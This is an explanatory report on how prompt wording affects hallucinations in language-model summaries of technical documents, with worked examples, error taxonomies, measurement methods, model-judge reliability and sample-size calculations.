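# Prompting language models to reduce hallucinations in summaries of technical documents

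## What counts as a hallucination in a technical summary, and how a prompt can affect it

A hallucination in a summary written by a language model is a statement that the source document contradicts or does not support. For example, a summary of a drug trial might list a side effect that nobody in the trial had, or claim that a result found only in adults also applies to children. People often try to prevent such errors by changing the prompt, the text that instructs the model. They forbid outside information, add examples, ask for quotations before the summary, or have the model check its own draft. In experiments, some of these changes have reduced errors and others have increased them.

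### Language models, prompts and technical documents

A language model generates text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. Training on a very large collection of text gives the model statistics about which tokens tend to follow which. To write a summary, it computes a probability for each possible next token given all the tokens so far, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. The document and the patterns from training both affect these probabilities, with no built-in boundary between them. *A pragmatic workflow for integrating large language models into toxicological risk assessment* warns that a model may rely on other learned patterns even when the user supplies the text to summarise.

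The prompt for a summary usually contains an instruction and the document. Many applications also have a system prompt, which consists of standing instructions that the developer places before the user's input. All of this has to fit into the context window, the most text the model can process at once. The limit used to be tight. Jaaouine and King (2025), in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Zero-Shot Scientific Summarisation*, used only paper abstracts because they expected full papers to exceed the input limit and lose their later pages. They cite an earlier experiment that failed at a limit of 4,096 tokens, or roughly 3,000 words. Current leading models accept documents many times that long.

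In this report, technical documents include research papers, clinical records, engineering and software reports, and legal and financial filings. Their readers act on exact quantities and the conditions attached to them, so a missing temperature or dose can do as much harm as a wrong conclusion.

### Hallucination, faithfulness and factuality

The word "hallucination" entered the field through machine translation, where it described translations unrelated to the source sentence. According to *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (2025), summarisation researchers then widened it to cover any part of a summary that the input document does not support, even if that part is factually correct. *HALoGEN* (2025), a test of language models on several tasks, applies the same rule to summaries.

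Faithfulness is the degree to which the source supports everything in a summary, and factuality is agreement with the world. The two often go together, but an answer can be factually right and still unfaithful. In an example from *The Map of Misbelief* (2025), the supplied text gives 2001 as the year Google was founded, but the model answers 1998, which is the correct year. A faithful summary can also be factually wrong when it repeats a mistake from the source.

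A true statement counts as an error in a summary if it is not supported by the source document. Readers assume that each sentence reports the document's content, so a true statement from elsewhere leads them to think the document has evidence it lacks. Anyone who checks the summary against the source will also be unable to find the statement there.

In *Summarization is Not Dead Yet*, Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues (2026) reasonably object that the strict rule, which checks a summary against its source alone, penalises human writers, who more often add background on purpose. They compared human summaries with those of five recent models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. Four of their five prompts forbade outside information, while the fifth, for science news, invited explanations of technical terms. Under source-only checking, the human summaries scored below the models' average only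 on the science news, and their scores recovered once the checks drew on outside knowledge. So the strict rule suits a prompt that asks only for the document's content. Someone who also wants explanations has to ask for them and check them differently.

Omission is a separate error, in which the summary leaves out relevant information that the source contains. *ExtractBench* (2026), which tests models on extracting data from documents, classifies a value as a hallucination when the source has none, and a missing value as an omission when the source has one. Every summary leaves things out, and what counts as relevant depends on the reader. The two errors need separate counts because a prompt can reduce one while increasing the other, as when a model avoids hallucinations by leaving out relevant information.

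### The types of error in an invented example

The following report is invented, and short enough to check by eye:

> We tested 48 battery cells at 25 °C. The additive raised median life from 810 to 890 charge cycles. In 12 cells at 45 °C, it had no effect.

It contains nothing about safety. Here is a faulty summary of it, also invented:

> The additive extends battery life by about 10% because it slows the breakdown of the electrolyte. The gain also appeared at 45 °C, although heat normally shortens battery life. The cells showed no safety problems.

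| Words in the summary | Content of the report | Assessment |
|---|---|---|
| "extends battery life" | A gain at 25 °C only | Overgeneralisation |
| "by about 10%" | 810 to 890 cycles, a rise of 9.9% | Supported |
| "because it slows the breakdown of the electrolyte" | No mechanism | Invented cause |
| "The gain also appeared at 45 °C" | No effect in 12 cells | Contradiction |
| "heat normally shortens battery life" | No such statement | Unsupported addition, though true |
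| "no safety problems" | No safety results | Unsupported addition |

The summary also omits the number of cells. The 10% figure is not in the report, but a faithful summary can include it because it follows from simple arithmetic.

Much of the literature calls contradictions "intrinsic" hallucinations and unsupported additions "extrinsic" ones, but usage varies. *The Map of Misbelief* uses "extrinsic" for failures of the model's own knowledge, and *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) finds several overlapping schemes in use, so the plain names "contradiction" and "unsupported addition" are safer. An invented cause is strictly a kind of unsupported addition, but it merits its own name because the two facts it connects can both be true even though the causal link is made up.

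Overgeneralisation means stating a finding more broadly than the source does. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, distinguish three forms. A summary can drop the quantity and make a claim about a whole category ("the additive extends battery life"), restate a past result as a present-tense truth, or turn a description into advice ("manufacturers should use the additive"). They compared summaries only with the source text and did not ask whether the broader claim might be justified on other grounds.

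Researchers differ on whether a dropped condition counts as a hallucination or only an omission. *From Tokens to Semantics* (2026), which grades summaries of financial texts, lists the omission of qualifiers among its ten types of hallucination. *Faithful, Unfaithful or Ambiguous?* (2025) places the removal of important qualifications among the cases that are hard to judge. A workable rule is that if a sentence without "at 25 °C" makes a broader claim than the report does, it is an overgeneralisation, whatever else the summary has left out.

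The most common type of hallucination seems to depend on the task and the model. Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025), in *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, had doctors check notes that GPT-4, now an old model, wrote from transcripts of medical consultations. Of the 191 sentences with hallucinations, 43% contained fabrications, 30% negated a clinically relevant fact, 17% mixed up unrelated topics and 10% gave a cause without support. *Artificial intelligence can match domain experts in evidence extraction and critical appraisal*, which tested GPT-5 among other models on cancer research papers, found few hallucinations, most of them misreadings of the text. *Beyond Literal Summarization* (2026) describes another pattern in recent models, plausible content that nobody can verify. A prompt that only forbids making things up may therefore fail to prevent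 many hallucinations.

### Causes that a prompt might act on

Lamba, Tiwari and Gaur (2026), in *Hallucinations in LLMs*, group the causes of hallucination by whether they arise in the training data, during training, or at inference, when the finished model generates text. A prompt acts only at inference, but it can still influence how strongly the earlier causes affect the output.

A model can mix knowledge from its training with what the source says. The remark about heat in the battery summary would be a typical case. Researchers test this by giving a model a passage that contradicts the answer it would give without it. In *Task Matters*, Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025) told six models to answer multiple-choice questions from the passage alone, and all six did worse when the passage contradicted their training knowledge. GPT-5.2 had the largest drop, scoring about 31 percentage points lower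 on implausible passages that contradicted its prior belief than on passages that agreed with it. When the models only had to copy out a sentence, the conflict had little effect.

Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, found a much milder effect than Sun and colleagues. Given a single sentence that contradicted a fact such as the director of a film, Claude Sonnet 4.6 followed the sentence 99.1% of the time and GPT-5.5 98.4%. The rates fell to 85.1% and 84.0% if the model had first given its own answer. The prompt's wording also mattered a great deal. The five models almost always followed the text when the prompt said "Based ONLY on document", but only between 6% and 71% of the time when it said "Use your own knowledge". Differences in the passages probably explain part of the disagreement between the two studies. Sun and colleagues found their largest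 gap with text rewritten to be implausible, whereas Jeripity Venkata swapped in another name of the same kind. A surprising but credible finding in a research paper is somewhere between these two kinds of text in plausibility.

*MemoReason* (2026) uses a cleaner design, with factual and fictitious documents built on the same templates, and also found lower performance on the fictitious ones. The effect of training knowledge on how models use a document is therefore well tested. But these experiments used questions with definite answers, and the rates may not be the same in summaries, where the model can add a fact without contradicting anything.

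Compression is a second possible cause. A summary has to leave out most of the document, and omitting a condition can make a narrow finding seem broad. *When Summaries Distort Decisions* (2026) tested the effect of compression on company filings and earnings calls. Two models made decisions from the full text and again from summaries. When the models reread the full text, their decisions changed for 7.0% of the filings and 5.7% of the calls. When they read summaries instead, the rate more than doubled for each of the four models used to write them. This suggests that compression removes or reweights evidence that matters. But a changed decision doesn't show that the summary contained a hallucination, because leaving out evidence can change a decision even if everything in the summary is true.

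The evidence that shortness itself causes hallucination is weak. In *A Red Teaming Framework for Large Language Models* (2026), a length limit cut the rate of unfaithfulness from 9.0% to 5.6% for Llama-70B but raised it from 15.67% to 18.2% for Jais-70B. Some of Llama-70B's improvement may be trivial, because a shorter text has fewer places for an error. Liu and colleagues found that human writers compressed their sources more than the models did, yet annotators rated the human summaries more faithful. In *Hallucinate at the Last in Long Response Generation* (2025), the last part of a summary was usually the least faithful, and it got worse as summaries grew longer. What the model leaves out probably matters more than how much it leaves out, but none of these experiments isolates that effect.

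The best causal evidence concerns requests for information that the document doesn't contain. Prompts for technical summaries often include a template, and the battery report has no information to put under a heading such as "Safety". Usman (2026), in *PhantomFill*, gave thirteen models the same input and question and changed only the format of the answer. In one kind of test, the input was a social-media post that showed the number of replies but not their text, and the question was how people had reacted. GPT-5.5 made up a reaction in one of 40 trials when it answered in free prose, but in all 40 when it had to fill in a form with a required field for sentiment. With the required field, ten of the thirteen models made up a reaction in every trial. Claude Haiku 4.5 never did, but only because it refused to complete the form.

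The kind of field also mattered. On support tickets for calls that nobody had transcribed, GPT-5.5 chose a customer sentiment from the fixed list in all 20 trials, but in the open text field for a quotation it never made one up and wrote that none was available. Only the format varied, so it caused the change, at least for posts and tickets. Nobody has shown that the effect is as large for research papers or clinical records. Usman suggests that training enforces the format more strictly than it encourages admitting ignorance, but this is conjecture because the experiment did not vary the training.

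Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) offer a broader version of that explanation in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, arguing that training and evaluation reward guessing. Most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so guessing can raise a model's score but never lower it. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) adds that the human raters whose preferences shape later training often favour confident, fluent answers over hedged ones. If the argument carries over to summaries, a model will tend to write a complete-looking safety section when it should leave a gap. That is plausible, but neither paper tests it on summaries.

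A prompt cannot undo this training. It can include permission to leave a gap, but that may not be enough. Kalai and colleagues asked the model DeepSeek-V3 to give Kalai's birthday only if it was known, and got three different wrong dates in three attempts.

### Causes outside the reach of a prompt

Some errors originate in pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. Kalai and colleagues prove that a model generates errors at least roughly twice as often as it would misjudge whether a statement is valid if used as a classifier. Birthdays, for example, follow no pattern, so if 20% of those in the training data appear there exactly once, the model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong after pretraining. Summarizing is easier because the document supplies the facts, but a model can still use them incorrectly. When asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", DeepSeek-V3 answered "2" or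 "3" in ten trials, even though the word was in the prompt.

*The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) reviews a stronger theoretical result, a proof that no language model can be free of hallucination on all inputs. The proof rules out a prompt that prevents hallucination on every input, but it has no bearing on how often a given model will err on a ten-page test report.

Tables may be especially difficult for models to summarize. A model processes a table as one long string of tokens, and *Why LLMs Hallucinate on Structured Knowledge* (2026) suggests that this weakens the table's structure and lets knowledge from training dominate. The paper looks for correlations between the model's internal activity and its errors, so the causal claim remains a hypothesis. The prompt writer can choose the table's layout, but not how the network processes it.

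Hallucinations also depend on choices people make outside the prompt, such as temperature and model size. Temperature controls how much randomness enters the choice of words, and Peters and Chin-Yee found fewer overgeneralisations at 0 than at 0.7. *When Less is More* (2026) trained models of 0.6 to 90 billion parameters to compress text and found that the larger ones were more likely to replace facts in the source with their own knowledge. These models were trained specifically for compression, so the result may not hold for a general model following a prompt.

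Instructions also can't restore text that never reached the model, whether because a scanner misread it or because it didn't fit in the context window. Some systems shorten the input automatically to save money. *An Empirical Study on Prompt Compression for Large Language Models* (2025) found that every such method it tested increased hallucination to some degree, and that lost information was a primary cause.

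## Measure the errors before changing the prompt

Summaries vary even when the prompt stays the same, so a new instruction can seem to work because the next two or three summaries happen to be good. Yesil Science's *Hospital AI Tool Hallucinates Twelve Percent of Time* (2026) describes a study of a summarisation tool in seven hospitals, where only 37.9% of 385 pairs of regenerated summaries matched in meaning. To find out whether a change helps, whoever writes the prompt needs to measure the error rate of the baseline prompt (the plain request for a summary), then measure the altered prompt's error rate in the same way on the same documents.

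### Checking a summary claim by claim

The sample should be drawn at random from the documents the prompt will handle, since people who choose by hand tend to pick tidy ones. Williams, Bains and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries*, drew two random sets of 100 from 202,059 emergency visits in San Francisco. They developed their prompt on one set and measured errors only on the other, so they could not tune it to the test documents. GPT-4 and the older GPT-3.5 wrote a discharge summary from each doctor's note. Two emergency medicine residents independently compared each summary with its note, and a senior physician settled any disagreements they could not resolve.

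Those reviewers worked through ten aspects of each visit, such as allergies and test results. Claim-level checking is a finer method that splits the summary into single statements and tests each one against the source. The table in the previous section is a small example, where the report supports one of the six claims in the faulty battery summary.

When the checker splits a summary into claims, each claim should keep its conditions. A faithful summary might include the sentence "In 12 cells at 45 °C, the additive had no effect." If the checker shortens this to "the additive had no effect", the claim becomes false, and the checker's mistake is counted as an error in the summary.

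A causal link should also count as a separate claim. In *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries*, a model wrote that doctors had decided to increase a patient's diabetes medication because of worsening control. The doctors had actually increased the dose because the patient tolerated the starting dose, and the repeat blood test hadn't happened yet. Someone who checked only whether the dose went up would have marked the sentence correct.

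Three labels are enough for most purposes: supported, contradicted, and absent from the source. In *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a reporting checklist for studies of medical summaries, Khoruzhaya, Varyukhina and colleagues (2026) ask for at least two independent experts per review. They also ask researchers to describe how they kept reviewers from knowing which summaries came from a model. In a comparison of prompts, the equivalent is to hide which prompt produced each summary.

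Counting errors gives a misspelt name the same weight as a wrong dose, so each error also needs a grade for severity. Williams and colleagues had a senior physician score the potential harm of every GPT-4 error from 0 (none) to 7 (death). The average was only 0.57, with hallucinations at 0.42 and omissions at 0.67. But one hallucination scored 6. The summary gave the diagnosis as vertigo, probably from a stroke, when the patient had a migraine. For an engineering report, two grades might be enough, one for errors that would change a reader's decision and one for the rest.

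Omissions need a different procedure, because nobody can find a missing fact by reading the summary. Before seeing any summaries, the checker lists the facts a good one must contain. For the battery report, the list might be the number of cells, the gain at 25 °C and the lack of effect at 45 °C. The list depends on the reader's purpose. Khoruzhaya and colleagues note that in radiology, a summary has to preserve the site and size of each finding.

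When a summary omits something, the checker also has to confirm that the model received it. Missing information was the most common problem in a 2026 hospital pilot described by epocrates, a medical information service. Many of the missing items were events that happened after the model wrote its overnight draft, or laboratory data stored outside the clinical notes.

Preparing the sample can create errors too. Reviewers described 48 hallucinations in the GPT-4 summaries that Williams and colleagues tested. In 15 of those hallucinations, the model had filled in words removed from the notes to protect privacy. Notes in ordinary use do not have those gaps. Test documents should reach the model in the same form as the real ones, including any scanning errors or broken tables.

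### Rates per claim, per sentence and per summary

Suppose 100 summaries contain 1,000 sentences and 2,000 claims. Checkers find 30 hallucinated claims, which fall in 28 sentences and 22 summaries. The hallucination rate is then 1.5% by claim, 2.8% by sentence, or 22% by summary.

The rate per summary is the chance that a summary contains at least one hallucination. It falls automatically when summaries get shorter. The rate per claim corrects for length, but a prompt can lower it by leading the model to pad the summary with easy, true statements. Anyone comparing two prompts should report both rates and the average summary length.

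Mixing up these denominators causes much confusion about medical summaries. Khoruzhaya and colleagues cite a review in which hallucination rates ranged from 1.47% to 61.6%, and attribute the spread to task complexity and evaluation method. The 1.47% comes from Asgari and colleagues, who ran eighteen experiments on clinical notes and found hallucinations in 191 of about 13,000 sentences. Williams and colleagues also tested GPT-4 but counted by summary, and their rate of 42% looks nearly thirty times worse.

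Most of that gap disappears when both rates use the same denominator. The 100 summaries had a median length of 235 words. At about 15 words a sentence, they contained very roughly 1,570 sentences, so 48 hallucinations come to about 3% of sentences. Without the 15 hallucinations that came from removed words, the rate is about 2%.

Studies also define hallucination differently. Williams and colleagues counted a statement as a hallucination only if the note did not contain the correct information. If the note did contain it, they called the error an inaccuracy, and they found inaccuracies in 10% of the GPT-4 summaries. Both are hallucinations under this report's definition. *Artificial intelligence hallucinations in large language models for medical education and healthcare*, a scoping review of 21 sources, did not pool the rates because the definitions, models, settings and outcome measures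 varied too much. The midpoint of the range from 1.47% to 61.6% is therefore not an estimate of a typical rate.

### Why overlap metrics miss errors

Checking claims by hand is slow, so many researchers use an overlap metric instead, an automatic score of how much wording or meaning two texts share. Jaaouine and King, for example, relied on such metrics in their experiment with abstracts from yeast research. The best-known is ROUGE, which counts the n-grams, or runs of n consecutive words, that a summary shares with a reference text. The reference is usually a summary written by a person, but it can also be the source document. The calculation has three parts:

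> Recall = shared n-grams ÷ n-grams in the reference
>
> Precision = shared n-grams ÷ n-grams in the summary
>
> F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

ROUGE-1 counts the single words that a summary shares with the reference, and ROUGE-2 counts the shared pairs of adjacent words. A word that occurs twice in the summary and once in the reference counts as one match.

The battery report from the previous section has 29 words, ignoring punctuation and symbols. Here is an invented summary that reverses its last finding:

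> The additive raised median life from 810 to 890 charge cycles. In 12 cells at 45 °C, it had an effect.

This summary has 21 words, and all of them except "an" occur in the report. With the report as the reference, ROUGE-1 precision is 20/21, or 0.95, recall is 20/29, or 0.69, and the F1 score is 0.80. The next table compares the summary with three faithful texts.

| Text | Faithful? | ROUGE-1 F1 | ROUGE-2 F1 |
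|---|---|---|---|
| The whole report, copied | Yes | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| The summary above, with "no effect" restored | Yes | 0.84 | 0.83 |
| The summary above, with the finding reversed | No | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| "At 25 °C the additive made cells last about 10% longer, but it did not help at 45 °C." | Yes | 0.42 | 0.26 |

Reversing a finding lowers the ROUGE-1 score by 0.04 points, while paraphrasing the report lowers it by more than ten times as much. A copy of the report gets the best score, 1.00, even though it isn't a summary. If the reference were a human summary, the copy would no longer score 1.00, but changing "no" to "an" would still lower the score very little.

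Embedding-based scores, such as BERTScore, are designed to compare meaning instead of spelling. A language model converts each word into a long list of numbers, called an embedding, which reflects how the word is used in its context. BERTScore matches every word in one text with the most similar word in the other and averages the similarities. This gives credit for synonyms, so the paraphrase in the table should score better than it does under ROUGE. But "had no effect" and "had an effect" share a topic and nearly all their words, so their embeddings can still be close. Khoruzhaya and colleagues warn that ROUGE and the similar metric BLEU measure surface similarity and may be insufficient for medical text. The same warning applies to any document in which a single "not" or digit changes the result.

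A prompt that tells the model to stay close to the source's wording will usually raise its overlap scores, whether or not it prevents hallucinations. Experiments that report only these scores are therefore weak evidence about faithfulness.

### Model judges

A model judge is a language model that checks whether a source supports a claim. It can check thousands of claims in an afternoon and, in principle, detect when a claim reverses the source's finding.

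Stenzl, Rogers and colleagues tested this approach on cancer research in *Enhancing the quality and trustworthiness of large language model-generated summaries* (2026). Ten models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, summarised the titles and abstracts of papers on prostate cancer. Five of the ten then split these summaries, and a set of lay summaries written by people, into 19,646 facts. This is an average of 87 facts for each of the 226 summaries, so many of the facts probably repeat one another. The same five models judged each fact, and it counted as a hallucination if at least three of them found no support for it in the title and abstract.

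Human experts reviewed 631 facts, some of which had been deliberately falsified using GPT-4o. Stenzl and colleagues measured agreement with kappa, which is 0 when two raters agree no more often than chance would produce and 1 when they always agree. Kappa was 0.67 between the panel of models and the panel of experts, compared with 0.43 among the individual experts and 0.40 among the individual models. Agreement can be higher between panels than within them because voting cancels some of the individual raters' mistakes.

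The 0.67 agreement figure probably overstates the judges' performance slightly. It is based on requiring at least four judges to accept a fact, a threshold the researchers singled out because it gave the best agreement on these same facts. Contradictory facts are also easier to recognise than the subtle distortions that models produce unprompted. In a separate test, the judges caught fewer of the falsified facts when the changes were subtle. The published hallucination rates require only three votes, so requiring four would have either left them unchanged or raised them.

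By that looser rule, the hallucination rate was 9.6% for the models' scientific summaries and 40.6% for the human lay summaries. The two rates aren't directly comparable, because the two groups summarised different papers for different readers. The human summaries came from a collection based on the journals of PLOS and eLife. Lay summaries add background, which counts against them when they are checked only against the source, and Stenzl and colleagues suggest this as the likely reason for much of the gap. The judges saw only the title and abstract, so a person who had read the full paper could also lose marks for reporting a result from it.

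Comparisons on the same patients are less favourable to the models. In *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries*, clinicians gave the model's summary the higher average rating for only 25 of 70 simulated patient records. Becker's Hospital Review's *How NYU Langone is combating ‘automation bias’* describes a pilot on 100 hospital admissions. Residents edited a smaller share of the model's drafts than of the physicians' summaries, but senior physicians flagged more inaccuracies in the model's drafts, so the amount of editing is a poor substitute for checking against the source.

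Newer models make better judges, though they still make many mistakes. In *FaithLens*, Si, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared judges on twelve sets of claims labelled by people. Out of 100, GPT-4o averaged 76.1, o3 82.1, GPT-4.1 83.0 and DeepSeek-V3.2 in its reasoning mode 84.4. A much smaller model they trained only for this task did better than GPT-5.2. Scores also varied widely between tasks. For example, o3 scored 92.2 on one set and 67.8 on a set of news summaries. Most of the sets are not scientific text, so a judge's average is a weak guide to how it will do on a test report full of units and tolerances.

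In a competition on detecting hallucinated claims in scientific content, Khoa and Văn (2025, *A.M.P at SciHal2025*) got better results when their judge chose among detailed labels, which they then merged into broader ones, than when it chose among the broad labels directly. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (2025) found that giving the judge examples of hallucinations labelled by people improved it substantially.

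A judge's mistakes also shrink the apparent difference between two prompts. Suppose a judge catches 80% of hallucinated claims and wrongly flags 10% of faithful ones. If 10% of claims are hallucinated, it will correctly flag 8% of all claims and wrongly flag another 9%, for an apparent rate of 17%. If a new prompt halves the true rate to 5%, the apparent rate drops only to 13.5%, a reduction of about a fifth.

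The remedy is to label a random sample of the claims by hand and compare those labels with the judge's. Khoruzhaya and colleagues ask researchers to report the judge's model and version, its prompt and its agreement with human raters. The sample should include claims from both prompts' summaries, because the judge's errors may differ between them. For instance, the judge might rate a summary full of quotations as well supported even when the quotations don't support its conclusions.

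### Starting rates for recent models

Vectara, a company that sells tools for detecting hallucinations, runs a public leaderboard based on more than 7,700 articles of up to 32,000 tokens. The articles cover fields such as medicine, law and technology, and about half are complex texts, including an excerpt from the reference manual of an electronic device. Vectara's own detection model gives each summary a score between 0 and 1, and anything below 0.5 counts as hallucinated. The published rate is therefore the share of summaries counted as hallucinated, excluding articles that the model being tested declined to summarise.

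When Vectara introduced this version of the leaderboard, the lowest rate was 3.3%, for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small and cheap model. The newer and far more capable Gemini 3 Pro was at 13.6%, and GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4 were all above 10%, so a more capable model does not necessarily write more faithful summaries. Rates were consistently higher for the complex articles and tended to rise with length, so models could well do worse than these averages on long technical reports.

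The test has limited use as a starting point. Vectara's prompt already tells the model to use only the passage, infer nothing and leave out its own knowledge, so the test doesn't measure the rates for a plain request. The detector also makes errors, which matter more when the true rate is low. Labs have since replaced most of these models, so the figures give only a rough idea of what to expect from their successors.

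The September 2026 hospital study that Yesil Science describes examined Epic IP Insights, a product in daily use that summarises patient records. An automatic detector split 671 summaries into 40,452 claims and flagged 11.79% of them. The headline's "Twelve Percent of Time" is misleading because the rate is a share of claims. Each summary had about 60 claims, of which seven were flagged on average, so very few summaries can have had none flagged unless the errors were heavily clustered.

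The researchers checked the detector against physicians on five summaries, and the two agreed on all but nine of 295 claims (96.95%). If the detector made the same proportion of mistakes elsewhere, and all in one direction, the true hallucination rate could be from about 9% to 15%. Five summaries are too few to rule out a higher error rate. The summaries also drew on an average of only 5.8% of each patient's available notes, so they may well have had serious omissions, which the hallucination rate does not measure.

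Physicians in the pilot that epocrates describes reported far less made-up content, at 2%. They put missing information at 25% and factual mistakes at 20%. A busy doctor reading a draft will notice a wrong diagnosis, but is unlikely to check 60 claims against the record as a detector does. The two studies' results may differ partly for this reason and partly because their tools and definitions differed.

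These figures can't replace a measurement on one's own documents, but they suggest that a first check of a recent model could find hallucinations in anywhere from a few per cent of summaries to nearly all, depending on how long the documents are and how strict the check is.

### How many summaries a comparison needs

Suppose that 10% of the summaries from the baseline prompt contain a hallucination, and that the author hopes a new instruction will cut this to 5%. Chance alone can make one prompt look better, so the test needs enough summaries to separate a real fall from luck. By convention, researchers accept a 5% risk of announcing a difference, in either direction, when none exists. They also ask for 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real. The number of summaries needed for each prompt is approximately:

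> n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two error rates, 1.96 corresponds to the 5% risk and 0.84 to the 80% power. With rates of 0.10 and 0.05:

> n = 7.84 × (0.09 + 0.0475) ÷ 0.0025 ≈ 431

So the comparison needs about 430 summaries per prompt, or 860 in all. Detecting a larger effect, such as a fall from 40% to 20%, takes only about 80 per prompt, and a study the size of the one by Williams and colleagues could include that many.

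The formula applies when each prompt gets its own set of documents. Running both prompts on the same documents usually requires fewer of them, because a difficult document then affects both prompts. If the new prompt corrected 6% of the summaries and spoiled 1%, for the same net gain of five percentage points, about 220 documents would be enough. The analysis then needs a paired test, such as McNemar's test, which uses only the documents where exactly one prompt failed.

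The calculation has to treat the document as the unit, even when the published rate is per claim, because claims from one summary are not independent. If the model misreads a table, it may get five claims wrong at once. Fifty summaries can easily contain 1,000 claims, but these carry less information than 1,000 claims from separate documents.

Few people who write prompts will check hundreds of summaries by hand. A smaller sample still shows which types of error occur, which may be enough to decide what to try first. But it can't show that a prompt is safe, because even if 30 summaries contain no hallucinations, the true rate could be close to 10%.

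## Limit the summary to the document and say what to write when information is missing

If a first check of the baseline prompt finds unsupported additions or omissions, the most direct response is to tell the model which text it may use and what to do when that text lacks information. A general request to be accurate gives neither instruction, and Peters and Chin-Yee found that it made overgeneralisation more common.

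### Source restriction

A source restriction is an instruction to use only what the supplied document states. For the battery report, it could read:

> Summarise the report below. Use only what it states and add nothing from your own knowledge. You may calculate from its numbers.

Limiting the summary to the document is meant to prevent unsupported additions, including true ones. In the faulty summary of the battery report, this instruction rules out the remark about heat, the invented cause and the claim about safety. It gives less protection against the false claim of a gain at 45 °C, because a model can misread the report without drawing on outside knowledge.

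The prompt allows calculation because a broad instruction such as "do not infer" can stop the model from doing basic arithmetic or combining facts from different parts of a document, according to Google Cloud's *Gemini 3 prompting guide*. The guide recommends allowing calculations and logical deductions from the text while forbidding outside information. A narrower permission is probably safer for technical summaries. Calculating the 10% gain in battery life takes only arithmetic, but a model that may deduce freely could also present its own explanation of how the additive works as a deduction.

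Telling a model to use only the source seems to work well for single facts, as in Jeripity Venkata's tests with contradictory sentences. Summaries are harder, and several leading models still had hallucination rates above 10% with Vectara's prompt, which also restricts them to the source. Vectara uses the same prompt in every test, so its figures don't show how many errors the restriction prevented.

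Software can enforce part of the restriction. *Multi-Modal FHIR Sensor Fusion for Real-Time Clinical Decision Support* describes a system that turns readings from hospital sensors into a three-sentence text. The prompt supplies every number the text should mention and tells the model to add nothing else. A filter then rejects any text containing a number that it cannot trace to the prompt, which limits fabrication but not misinterpretation. For the battery report, such a filter would accept "890 cycles at 45 °C" because both numbers are in the report, but reject the correct "10%" because that number is not.

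### Older wordings that point to the source

Prompt writers sometimes add "according to the document" instead of an explicit restriction. The best-known experiment on this kind of phrase, *According to* (Weller, Marone and colleagues, 2023), added instructions such as "Answer according to Wikipedia" to general-knowledge questions. But it supplied no document, so the models had to recall Wikipedia from their training data. The score was the share of 25-character strings in the answer that also occur verbatim in Wikipedia.

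The best instruction was "Respond to this question using only information that can be attributed to Wikipedia". It raised the score by 5% to 105%, depending on the model and the set of questions. Answers with higher scores also contained fewer hallucinations. In samples of 50 answers, Weller and colleagues found hallucinations in 20% of the lowest-scoring answers and 6% of the highest-scoring.

But more quotation did not always mean more correct answers. On one set of questions, a prompt ending with a claim to have found a direct quote on Wikipedia raised ChatGPT's quotation score from 32.8 to 33.8, while the share of correct answers fell from 32.9% to 27.6%. The experiment shows that a model can shift its wording towards a named source when asked, but it gives no direct evidence about faithfulness to a document in the prompt.

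*Context-faithful Prompting for Large Language Models* (2023) is closer to the summary task because its models received a text. It compared plain instructions to read the text with "opinion-based" prompts, which present the text as somebody's statement and ask what that person thinks. For the battery report, such a prompt might quote the report as an engineer's words and ask what the additive does at 45 °C in the engineer's opinion. Because the question is about one person's view, a memorised answer should no longer be enough. Opinion-based wording was one of the two most effective methods in the paper, but the tests used questions about a text, not summaries.

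Later work gives little reason to prefer such indirect wording now. If recent models nearly always follow a contradictory sentence when told to use only the document, indirect wording can hardly improve the result for single facts. *CUB* (2025) tests prompting among other techniques for making models use supplied text, but it counts a model as correct when it ignores an irrelevant passage and keeps its own answer, which would be an error in a summary. In one published case, a model changed its answer from "False" to "None" after receiving an irrelevant passage, and the benchmark scored this as a failure.

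Another early idea was to have the model label the errors in its own summary. *Don't Believe Everything You Read* (Vakharia, Joshi and colleagues, 2023) tested this on chat messages with GPT-4 and Llama 2. Adding the labels to a prompt with one example raised ROUGE-1 from 0.40 to 0.47, but the study did not count the errors in these summaries.

### Wording for gaps in the document

A source restriction doesn't settle what the model should write when someone asks for an item that the document lacks. A not-reported rule does:

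> If the report does not give an item, write "not reported". Do not guess.

The rule is meant to stop a model from inventing content to fill a requested heading. The battery report doesn't cover safety, so the model should now write "Safety: not reported". The faulty summary claimed that the cells showed no safety problems, which implies that somebody looked for them. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 prompting guide* also warns that missing evidence should not automatically become a factual "no". The summary should still report the lack of effect at 45 °C as a finding, because the researchers did test it.

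Other wordings can serve the same purpose, such as the "unknown" option that Asgari and colleagues gave a model writing clinical notes. Some prompts tell the model to leave the item out. In an example from Google's *Prompt design strategies*, the model turns a fast-food order into a list and omits whatever the customer didn't order. This loses no information, because a missing item means the customer ordered none. In a technical summary, however, a missing safety line could mean that the report has no safety results or that the model overlooked them.

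"Not reported" is therefore more useful to the reader, and a checker can test it against the source. It can also be false, for example if the report gives a result at 45 °C but the model writes "Result at 45 °C: not reported". The summary then contradicts the report and omits an important limit on the finding, so the checker should record both a hallucination and an omission.

Permission to decline applies to questions of judgement, such as whether the additive is worth using in electric cars. Here the likely error is an unsupported conclusion. Anthropic's *Reduce hallucinations* suggests letting the model answer "I don't have enough information to confidently assess this." For the battery report, the instruction could also ask for the reason:

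> If the report does not support a conclusion, say so and name the information that is missing.

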